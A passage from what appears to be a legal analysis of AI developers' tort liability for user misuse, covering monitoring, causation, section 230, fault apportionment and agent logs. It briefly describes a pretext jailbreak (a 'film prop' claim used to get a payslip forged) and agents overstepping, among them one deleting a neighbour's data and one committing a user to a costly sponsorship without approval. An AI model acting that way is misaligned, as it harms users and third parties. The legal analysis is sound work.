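A developer can suspend an account on weaker evidence than it needs to report the user to the police, because it can restore the account if the user appeals successfully, but a mistaken report might send armed officers to someone's home. Suspension alone may not protect anyone, since a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

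Fraud allows milder responses. The loan-application filter in the earlier example blocked about 595 applications, of which 95 (16 per cent) were fraudulent. The software firm could pause all 595 and ask each applicant for proof of identity, without accusing anyone of a crime.

Looking at behaviour over time may improve these numbers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that look for subtle signs of risk as they build up. Outsiders need better data to judge whether such changes work. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) calls for openness rather than more police referrals. Developers could publish how many accounts they flag, review and report each year, and how many of those reports the police considered serious.

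### Whether looking for misuse should create liability

OpenAI is in a difficult position over Tumbler Ridge partly because it scanned conversations. Had it not done so, it would have had no flag to review and could have told the court that it knew nothing, so other developers may conclude that they are safer not monitoring conversations.

Lior worries about this too, but expects courts to reject willful blindness when a company has clear evidence that serious harm can occur. But the usual legal test is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a willfully blind company must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer that never built a detector might not qualify. Ordinary negligence law can still make that developer liable, as it can when a developer avoids asking about its customers.

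Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991, a New York court ruled that CompuServe, which did not screen users' posts, was not liable for a defamatory one. In 1995, another New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it did screen. Congress responded the next year with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

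Other laws deal with the incentive not to look in different ways. US online services have to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it but don't have to search for it, so a service that avoids looking has less to report. Banks have to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and the law protects them from customer lawsuits over these reports. This removes the advantage of not looking but also encourages banks to report anything doubtful. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year.

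The EU's Digital Services Act lets companies that host users' content look for illegal material voluntarily without losing their protection from liability. A host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life must promptly tell the authorities. Whether these rules cover a chatbot is unsettled.

A court or legislature could start by expecting every developer of a capable foundation model to monitor for the most serious harms, so that no developer gains by choosing not to monitor. It could protect developers that suspend or report users in good faith. It could treat an automatic flag as a reason to review the account promptly, not as proof that the company knew of a crime. A developer would then be at greatest legal risk if it ignored its own reviewers or left serious flags unread.

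*Gavalas v. Google* shows why flags that nobody has read should still help establish a developer's duty to act. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to Lior's description of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If only a human reviewer's conclusion could create a duty, a developer could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers.

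### Dividing the work between developer and intermediary

Each task should go to the business that has the information to do it well:

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look for patterns across customers | Developer | Only the developer sees all the traffic |
| Connect several accounts to one person | Software firm | It has logins, devices and payment details |
| Check whether an application is true | Lender | It can verify identities and phone employers |
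| Keep logs of requests | Software firm, if the developer has agreed not to | Someone must be able to investigate later |
| Suspend a user | Software firm first, then the developer | The firm can hear the user's side, and the developer can act if the firm doesn't |
| Report a crime | Whoever can identify the suspect | Police can do little with a scrambled code |

In the loan case, the developer's software might detect that 300 applications from three firms name the same employer. The developer sends each firm the employer's name and the safety identifiers involved, and asks for an answer within two working days. One firm finds that 40 of its accounts share a payment card, suspends them and alerts its lenders, which stop any loans they haven't yet paid out. Another firm doesn't reply, so the developer blocks the identifiers itself, and suspends the firm if new ones appear with the same employer.

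If a user seems about to attack someone, two days is far too long. The developer should phone the firm at once, and call the police itself if it can't quickly reach anyone who knows who the user is. Its contract with the firm should require an emergency contact and allow both companies to give the police the information they need.

The developer has to act alone if the software firm appears to be part of the scheme, like the operator of the Telegram bot. Small firms need more help. The two founders of the medicines app can't review flags through the night, so the developer might do more of the monitoring and charge for it, or limit what the app can do until the founders can pay someone else to monitor it. A large bank might insist on doing all the monitoring itself for privacy reasons. The developer could agree if the bank shows how it will detect misuse and promises to report serious cases,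 but the developer should still run automatic filters for the worst harms.

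## Decide whether the user's wrongdoing ends the developer's liability

If the developer's software flagged the 300 loan applications that named one invented employer and nobody read the flags, the developer may have been careless. But it will argue that the fraud ring caused the losses. This argument might mean that the ring would have committed the same fraud without the model, which is a dispute about factual causation. Or it might mean that only the criminals should be legally responsible, even if the fraud would not have happened without the model, which is a dispute about legal causation, or proximate cause.

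### What the wrongdoer could have found elsewhere

Jurors decide factual causation by asking whether the victim would probably have escaped harm if someone had read the flags and blocked the ring. The ring might then have given up, switched to another company's model, downloaded an open one or written the applications by hand.

Much depends on whether the user could easily have managed without the model. Someone who asks it which cleaning products give off poisonous fumes could have read the answer on the bottles. A fraud ring that uses it to turn stolen details into 300 consistent loan applications in a weekend would otherwise have needed several good writers. But if the ring was defrauding lenders at the same rate before it used the model, the model probably changed little.

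Under the usual standard of proof, all the victims or none can end up proving causation, even when the model made only some of the frauds possible. Suppose all 300 applications succeeded, and the ring could have managed only 60 without the model. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, each has an 80 per cent chance of being among the extra 240, so all 300 can prove causation. If the ring could have managed 200 without the model, each victim's chance falls to 33 per cent and they all lose, even though the model made 100 frauds possible. Some courts award partial damages for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases.

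A developer could also argue that blocking the ring from its model might have achieved nothing if three other companies' models would have written the same applications. Each of the four developers could make this argument, so each company's defence gets stronger as the industry gets more careless. A court might find that hard to accept, but it would have to stretch the ordinary test to avoid that result.

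### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts used to presume that a deliberate crime cut off the liability of anyone who had carelessly made it possible. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), gasoline spilled from a derailed tank car in Louisville and exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck it to light a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no duty to anticipate arson.

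Section 448 of the Restatement (Second) keeps a weaker version of this presumption. A third party's crime ends the defendant's liability unless the defendant should have realised, when it acted carelessly, that it might be creating an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it. Section 449 adds that the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is one of the reasons the conduct was careless. For example, theft does not excuse a hotel clerk who hands a room key to a stranger, since theft is the main reason to be careful with keys.

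New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Teenage employees stole chemicals from an unsecured high school laboratory and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and suffered burns. The school authorities were still liable because they should have secured the chemicals against theft.

The Restatement (Third) volume on physical and emotional harm has largely replaced the presumption with a general test. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's wrongdoing. When someone else's independent act is also a cause of the harm, section 34 limits the defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

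This limit matters for a model with many uses. If a fraud ring uses the model to write loan applications, the developer is not liable for the fraud just because it carelessly skipped testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. It can be liable if it carelessly left fraud flags unread, because fraud is the risk that made reading them important.

Courts still sometimes find a crime too unlikely to hold the supplier liable for it. The fertiliser in the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb had allegedly passed from its maker to a distributor and then a farm cooperative before the bombers bought it. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court applied section 448 and ruled for the maker. The judges reasoned that few people could obtain the right ingredients, mix them properly and set off such a bomb, so the maker had no reason to think the crime likely. A developer selling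 through intermediaries could cite this case, but its argument would be weaker if its model supplied the skill that few people used to have, because that would make the crime more likely.

### Blaming the model

A developer might also argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system.

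Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to get him a loan, and the agent forges a payslip that he never asked for. A California statute prevents both the customer and the developer from defending a lawsuit by saying that the agent did this by itself. The statute still allows other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a fraud ring chose to use the agent for loan fraud, the developer could therefore still blame the ring.

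The developer of the payslip-forging agent may still argue that it could not have foreseen the forgery. This is close to the argument California has banned, so a good deal depends on how precisely a developer must foresee a harm.

### How precisely the developer must foresee the crime

In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI is treating foreseeability as knowledge of a specific attack. A victim's lawyer would ask instead whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence.

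Most scholars who have written on the question prefer the general version. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews their work. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly asks whether the category of harm was foreseeable, and thinks negligence law needs refining rather than replacing. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure what courts will do, and Abungu expects that different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

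Weil applies his test to legal causation, but Abungu thinks duty is the more urgent problem. In states that rely heavily on foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, a judge who looks too closely at the details can end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu wants these courts to accept that it is foreseeable that autonomous AI agents may injure people through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse". Abungu argues that developers often choose performance over interpretability, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

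That argument is more convincing for malfunction than for misuse. The assistant in the loan case did what the ring asked, and a more interpretable model might have written the same applications. Abungu's proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the lenders.

"Injury through misuse" is so broad that almost any crime committed with an agent would qualify. This causes few problems at the duty stage, because Abungu would still have courts examine the facts closely when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness legally caused the harm. If courts used the same category for legal causation, it would exclude almost nothing. They could instead describe the risk as a careful developer would have when deciding whether to take the missing precaution. A developer deciding whether to hire people to read fraud flags would think about rings sending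 many false applications, but would not need to predict the invented employer's name.

### Knowing help

Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, so the lenders might instead sue the developer for aiding and abetting the fraud, which could make it liable for the money the fraudsters took. But the lenders would have to prove that the developer knowingly gave the fraudsters substantial help, and the US Supreme Court has recently interpreted such requirements strictly.

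In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, and the companies and their recommendation algorithms had treated ISIS like any other user.

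The family had sued under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets US nationals injured by international terrorism sue those who knowingly assist it. The Court interpreted that statute using general common-law principles, so its reasoning is likely to influence other aiding and abetting cases. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned that different facts might lead to different conclusions. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that a bank might fare worse than a social media platform because it knows more about its customers. A developer that has checked a customer's identity and approved its product is somewhere between the platform and the bank.

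Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that seven American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or the dealers who made them. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which supplied the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down". The Court did not treat the manufacturers' failure to police those dealers as participation in the dealers' crimes.

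For contrast, Justice Elena Kagan described a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, roughly 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A developer would resemble the pharmacy if it offered bulk discounts to the operator of a scam bot after the police had told it what the bot did.

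Mexico had to allege this kind of knowing involvement because a federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) notes that proving negligence alone would not have overcome that protection, and that the Court did not need to decide whether the manufacturers were negligent. AI developers have no equivalent statute, and they see far more of what their customers do than gun makers can.

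In the copyright case *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were illegally sharing music. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

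The Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's copying, known as contributory infringement, only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner must prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other routes to liability, including ordinary aiding and abetting.

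Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further involvement with the buyer after the sale, but a service provider can cut off a user when it learns what that user is doing. A developer that offers its model through an API can do the same.

*Cox* will make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). But the majority based its limits on liability on earlier copyright decisions and patent law, and did not consider what a careful company would have done. In a negligence case, a jury might think poorly of a company that cut off far more people for unpaid bills than for breaking the law.

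A warning helps the developer in cases like these. The majority counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that the company had discouraged infringement. Similarly, the usage policy in the loan case makes it hard to argue that the developer wanted anyone to commit fraud, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer took reasonable care.

A developer may be at greater risk of liability when its model writes the false statements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors said they had lost money to scammers who used Meta's AI tools to produce text and images for fraudulent Facebook advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a federal trial judge in California at first let claims for aiding fraud and for negligence proceed. The judge thought even a "cursory look" at the advertisements would have raised suspicion.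 Meta replied that software, not people, had reviewed them, but the judge held that choosing to use software does not allow a company to claim ignorance.

Goldman objects that the judge hardly considered when a machine "knows" something. A developer that scans millions of requests would have the same objection, since under the judge's reasoning every automatic flag might mean that the company knew about a crime.

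### Section 230

A judge may dismiss a case without considering causation if a statute protects the developer. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. For AI, the main dispute is whether a model's answer to a user's request counts as information from someone else.

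In *Bouck*, the judge decided that Meta could not use section 230 to get the claims dismissed. The scammers inspired the advertisements, but the new words were "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* under section 230. The victims in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements that the scammers had created themselves.

The investors in *Bouck* lost anyway in June. By arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, they made their case about misleading people into buying securities, and a federal securities statute bars such state-law claims. The statute would not affect a case about loans. But *Bouck* was a trial court's ruling on allegations, so other judges need not follow its reading of section 230.

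If they do, the result in the loan case may depend on who supplied each falsehood. The ring supplied the stolen names and the invented employer. If the model only tidied the ring's sentences, the developer could compare itself to Meta in *Suddeth*. But a payslip whose figures and layout came from the model is closer to the advertisements in *Bouck*.

Developers have not always raised section 230 as a defence. Character.AI did not raise it in one suit over its chatbots, which a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that some companies doubt it covers AI output. In July 2026, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least when defendants seek early dismissal.

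Some plaintiffs sue a developer directly over what its model wrote. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue defamation claims against Google over false statements he says its chatbot made about him. In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist who read its false answer that the answer could be wrong, and he did not believe it.

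### Free speech

Developers also argue that the First Amendment protects their models' output. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that the amendment barred all the tort claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Judge Conway was not ready to agree at such an early stage because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). She did accept that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. Those rights include receiving information, so a court could protect a chatbot's answers without deciding that a model can speak.

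Earlier cases about books suggest where the protection might end. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable for its contents. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book.

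A developer whose model gives general facts to someone who later commits a crime can compare itself to the publisher of the mushroom guide. The comparison is weaker for a forged payslip, because the First Amendment does not protect false documents that people use to obtain money. It is weaker still against a claim, like those in the Tumbler Ridge suits, that the developer should have acted on what it saw.

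### Users who defeat safeguards

The developer has a more sympathetic case if the ring had to trick the model into helping. Some people would say that a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard should always break the chain of causation, because he has shown that he knew the request was forbidden, and because the developer at least tried to stop him. A fixed rule would also be cheaper to apply than a trial about how filters work. A White House proposal on third parties' unlawful conduct would protect developers more broadly (see "Decide whether a statute should fix the division").

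People install safeguards because they expect someone to try to get past them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, victims sued Boeing, arguing that it should have made its cockpit doors harder to force open. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claims in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), because a hijacker breaking into the cockpit was the danger a secure door should prevent.

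A fixed rule would also reward developers for token safeguards. Suppose a model refuses to forge a payslip but agrees when the user says it is a prop for a film. That model is hardly safer than one with no safeguard, yet its developer would escape liability whenever a criminal told that lie. Courts would have to decide what counts as defeating a safeguard, including whether lying is enough. The hackers who told Claude they were testing clients' defences lied about who they were, as most fraudsters do.

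The law can punish the user and still hold the developer liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes separate criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI agent's safeguards and for developers whose systems cause public harm.

A better question is how easy the user's method was and how widely it was known. A one-sentence trick that has circulated online for six months is very different from a new attack that takes specialists seven hours. Jurors should judge both ease and familiarity as of the time of the crime, because almost any trick looks easy once someone has published it. They should also consider what the developer would have learned from reasonable testing.

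The ease and publicity of a method for bypassing safeguards are best treated as evidence of whether the developer was careless. An obscure method may deserve attention if the possible harm is terrible, and a famous one may be impossible to block without refusing thousands of honest users. If the developer took reasonable care, the negligence claim fails, and the court need not decide whether the user's crime broke the chain of causation. If the developer carelessly left a known method working, the risk of such a crime is what made the delay in fixing it careless, so under section 449 the crime does not excuse the developer.

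Suppose someone publishes the film-prop trick on 1 March, the developer could not reasonably have found it earlier, and a careful company would need two weeks to block it. If the ring forged a payslip on 10 March and used it to impersonate someone, that person could not blame the developer for not having blocked the trick yet. If the trick still worked in June, a person impersonated then would have a much stronger argument, though she would still have to show that the ring could not easily have got the payslip elsewhere.

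## Divide the loss

A developer that carelessly left the film-prop trick working will rarely be the only party at fault for the forged payslip. The fraud ring committed the crime, the software firm let one person open dozens of accounts, and the lender paid out without phoning an employer. A court has to decide how much each owes the victim, and who bears the loss when one cannot pay.

### How jurors share out fault

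In most US states, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault. The jury in *Webb*, for example, assigned 18 per cent to the asbestos broker. Under this system, called comparative fault, the victim's percentage reduces what she can recover. In many states she recovers nothing if her share reaches 50 or 51 per cent, and in a few she recovers nothing if she was at fault at all.

States also differ over what each defendant then owes. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything she is owed from any one defendant. That defendant can then ask the other wrongdoers to repay what it paid beyond its own share, which is called claiming contribution. The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out five alternative rules, three of which modify or combine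 these two.

Suppose a lender loses $1 million to the ring, and a court lets the lender sue despite the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss. The jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the ring, 20 per cent on the software firm, 15 per cent on the developer and 5 per cent on the lender. The ring has disappeared with the money.

| Rule | Developer pays | Software firm pays | Lender is left with |
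|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $150,000 | $200,000 | $650,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $950,000 | Up to $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant more than 50 per cent at fault | $150,000 | $200,000 | $650,000 |
| Several liability, with the ring's unpaid share divided among everyone else in proportion to fault | $375,000 | $500,000 | $125,000 |

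In the second row, the lender can collect from whichever parties it chooses, up to $950,000 in total. A developer that paid all of it could claim at least $200,000 back from the software firm, if the firm has the money, but nothing from the ring.

Texas uses the 50 per cent threshold in the third row. Illinois uses a threshold of 25 per cent, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability*, a 2020 chart of state rules. Connecticut reallocates unpaid shares among the remaining defendants in negligence cases but keeps joint and several liability for product claims, so a victim there could gain a good deal by persuading the court that a model is a product. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of the damages for distress.

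### The share of a criminal who cannot pay

Under Section 14 of the apportionment volume, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If the developer's carelessness was ignoring signs of fraud, it would owe the lender up to $750,000, its own 15 per cent share plus the ring's 60 per cent.

Some states reach a similar result by refusing to compare careless defendants with deliberate wrongdoers. Kansas's highest court thought it unfair to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to "the intentional fault of another that they had a duty to prevent". Florida and Tennessee have taken the same view.

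In Indiana, Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in Santelli's motel room, and Santelli's estate sued the motel's owner for failing to keep the place reasonably safe. The jury put 97 per cent of the fault on Pryor, 2 per cent on the owner and 1 per cent on Santelli. The estate was therefore awarded $41,400 of the $2.07 million in damages, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices affirm new trial in estate awarded $41,400 in hotel killing*.

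An intermediate appeals court adopted section 14, reasoning that a business can insure itself against this kind of liability, whereas a murderer cannot pay, and that the rule would deter careless security. The state's highest court reversed that part. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) gives the highest court's reasons. Indiana's statute requires jurors to count intentional acts as fault and has abolished joint and several liability. It also bars contribution, so under section 14 the owner would have had to pay Pryor's share with no right to recover it. The estate did get a new trial on how to divide the fault, and the judges noted that a jury may assign more fault to a careless landowner than to the criminal.

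The Alaska Supreme Court's *Pederson v. Barnes* (2006) is closer to the loan case because it concerned fraud. James Aiken became guardian to his orphaned niece and stole her money. Her therapist warned the court that he seemed to be spending it on himself. Aiken's lawyer, Lawrence Pederson, defended him with account statements from an investment company that did not exist and that Pederson had never tried to contact. By the time someone else discovered the theft, less than $200 of the $111,000 remained.

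The jury put 40 per cent of the fault on Pederson for the $8,473.61 that Aiken stole after the warning, but the trial judge ordered him to pay the whole amount. Alaska's highest court held that he owed only his 40 per cent, about $3,390, even though he had failed in a duty to protect the girl from this fraud. The legislature had chosen several liability and had considered cases like this one. A developer that ignored a software firm's warning about the ring could make the same argument in Alaska.

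When each defendant pays only its own share, the amount it owes depends on how the jury divides the fault, which is hard to predict. After an unidentified gunman shot James Carmichael in the car park of an Atlanta pharmacy, a jury put 95 per cent of the fault on the store, 5 per cent on Carmichael and none on the gunman. Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders* describes this $45 million verdict as one of the most notorious behind Georgia's 2025 reform of injury law. In cases about careless security, Georgia now presumes that most of the fault belongs to the criminal (Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025)). If the jury gives the criminal an unreasonably small share, the judge must order a new trial (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*). The rule covers property owners and security contractors,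 not AI developers, but developers could ask legislatures for a similar one.

People who favour several liability think it unjust that a company 2 per cent at fault should pay all the damages for a murder. The objection is that the victim was not at fault at all, yet several liability leaves her with the criminal's share of the loss. It also means that the worse the crime, the less a careless company is likely to pay for failing to prevent it.

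### What each rule would lead the companies to do

These rules also affect which precautions companies take. Suppose the loan assistant carries a 10 per cent chance each year of a fraud that costs its victims $30 million. The developer can add a filter for $0.4 million a year, and the software firm can check users' identities for $0.3 million a year. The numbers are invented:

| Precautions | Yearly chance of the fraud | Average yearly loss | Cost of precautions | Total yearly cost |
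|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $3.0m | None | $3.0m |
| Filter only | 6% | $1.8m | $0.4m | $2.2m |
| Identity checks only | 5% | $1.5m | $0.3m | $1.8m |
| Both | 3% | $0.9m | $0.7m | $1.6m |

The total cost is lowest when both companies act. If a warning ends the developer's liability, the developer will not buy the filter, because it would be spending $0.4 million to prevent losses that fall on other people. The software firm will still check identities if it is liable. The total cost is then $1.8 million a year, which is $0.2 million more than if both companies had acted.

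Suppose the developer always pays 30 per cent of the losses and the firm pays the rest. With the identity checks in place, the filter would cut the average loss from $1.5 million to $0.9 million. The developer would save 30 per cent of that $0.6 million, or $0.18 million, and would still omit the filter. If jurors blamed the ring so heavily that the developer paid only 2 per cent, the filter would save it $12,000 a year.

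A larger fixed share does not solve the problem. The developer gains from buying the filter only if it bears more than two-thirds of the losses. With the filter in place, the firm's checks save $0.9 million, so the firm gains from running them only if it bears more than one-third. Those shares add up to more than the whole loss, so no fixed split gives both companies a positive reason to act. At exactly two-thirds and one-third, both would break even.

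Negligence law can do better because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose each company must pay for the losses that its own missing precaution would have prevented. A developer without a filter would then owe $0.6 million a year, and a firm without identity checks would owe $0.9 million. Both would take their precautions, and the victims would bear the remaining $0.9 million in losses.

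This assumes that courts can tell which losses a missing precaution would have prevented. With identity checks in place, the filter would stop only two frauds in five. Without evidence that a particular fraud was one the filter would have stopped, the victim could not prove causation, and the developer would have no reason to buy the filter. If a log shows what the ring typed, an expert could settle the question by running the same requests through the filter.

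The result also depends on the firm being able to pay. If it has only $2 million in assets, it can never lose more than that. With the developer's filter installed but no identity checks, the chance of the fraud is 6 per cent, so the firm's expected liability is at most $0.12 million a year. The checks cost $0.3 million, so the firm skips them, and the total cost rises to $2.2 million.

Joint and several liability can help here if the developer was also careless, for example by selling to the firm without asking how it identified users. The developer would then have to cover what the firm could not pay. It would have good reason to insist on identity checks before supplying the model, or even to pay for them, since they prevent three times as much loss as they cost.

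The drawback is that a developer might stop selling to small firms altogether because it cannot easily tell which of its thousands of customers are careful. The two founders of the medicines app could lose access because they own too little, even if they behave well. A court can limit this by requiring proof that the developer itself was careless before making it pay on anyone else's behalf.

### What mock jurors did with blame for the AI

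The calculation assumed that courts assign fault accurately. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people assign fault when an AI system is involved (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). Their mock jurors were 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

Each participant judged two of four fictional accidents, each of which caused a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent deleted his neighbour's business data from a server they shared. In another, an AI system memorised an author's unpublished novel after an editor uploaded it, and other users extracted long passages. In each case, one company had developed and deployed the AI.

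Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault a third time, with a calculator showing how much each party would pay.

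About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that made the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell from 40 to 30 per cent, whereas it would have risen to 55 per cent if the company had taken on the AI's whole share, or to about 47 per cent if the AI's share had been divided proportionally among the other three.

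In 71 of the 97 judgments where participants blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of the AI's blame went to the victim, the user or both. But that figure includes participants who merely kept the remaining shares in proportion. In 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could account for this (27 per cent), the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share. The 73 per cent figure matters only if the company ought to take all the blame for its AI, a moral and legal claim that the experiment could not test.

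The researchers argue from these results that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. Users usually have less money than companies, so when blame moves from the AI to a user, the victim may never collect that part of her award. Under joint and several liability, she could collect it from the company if the company was also at fault. The rule would not help in the 23 judgments that moved blame only to the victim, because her own share of the blame reduces her award regardless.

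They also found little sign that jurors who know about the rule will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid, which is an obvious objection to the rule. Of 258 judgments by people who had learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 crossed it, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant assumed without evidence that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, then raised its share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, which would make it liable for everything.

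This is reassuring but not conclusive. The estimated effect of joint and several liability was 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error included an increase of up to 7.5 points. The researchers did not say who could afford to pay, whereas real jurors can guess that a well-known AI company is richer than a restaurant owner. The participants also decided without lawyers or other jurors to argue with them.

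The loan case differs from the experiment in two ways. First, participants could blame only people who had meant no harm. Even in a case about a fake kidnapping, the scammer was not one of the choices. Jurors who could blame a fraud ring might leave little fault for anyone else, as the first Santelli jury did. Second, the experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate software firm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such companies can settle this by contract, but a contract does not help a victim much when the firm has only $2 million.

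### Using the log to split fault between user and developer

Jurors might divide fault more consistently if they had a clearer method. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes one for agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Courts would look at the harmful step itself and use the log to find out how it related to what the user had asked for. The paper, published in June, distinguishes three situations:

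- **Using AI as a tool.** The user controls each step. Ordinary law on defects and warnings applies.
- **Planning together.** Either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the AI recommends something and the user carries it out.
- **Drift.** The agent pursues a goal that the user never set.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Yao treats this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal. But Heyneman had not chosen or approved that means, so most of the fault would fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could commit him to such a payment without asking. His share would grow if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

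When a person follows the AI's advice, the loss would be split according to what the screen showed. If a legal research tool presents invented cases as real, its developer may be liable for misleading the lawyer. If the tool labels the cases as unverified and the lawyer files them anyway, the lawyer is mainly at fault. When drift causes the loss, the user would bear no liability and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

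Yao would expect a reasonable developer to make agents ask before taking high-risk steps, show how reliable their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If the company in charge of the logs failed to keep them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case. That would make zero-retention contracts riskier for developers, because one that deletes logs at a bank's request might later have to explain to a jury why they are missing.

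Some of the legal comparisons are strained. Yao likens an agent that chooses its own methods to an independent contractor, and a drifting agent to an employee who abandons his work for his own purposes. The law normally holds the contractor or the employee liable in both cases. An AI cannot pay, so Yao puts the developer in its place, a substitution that needs its own justification. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may learn to click through requests for approval.

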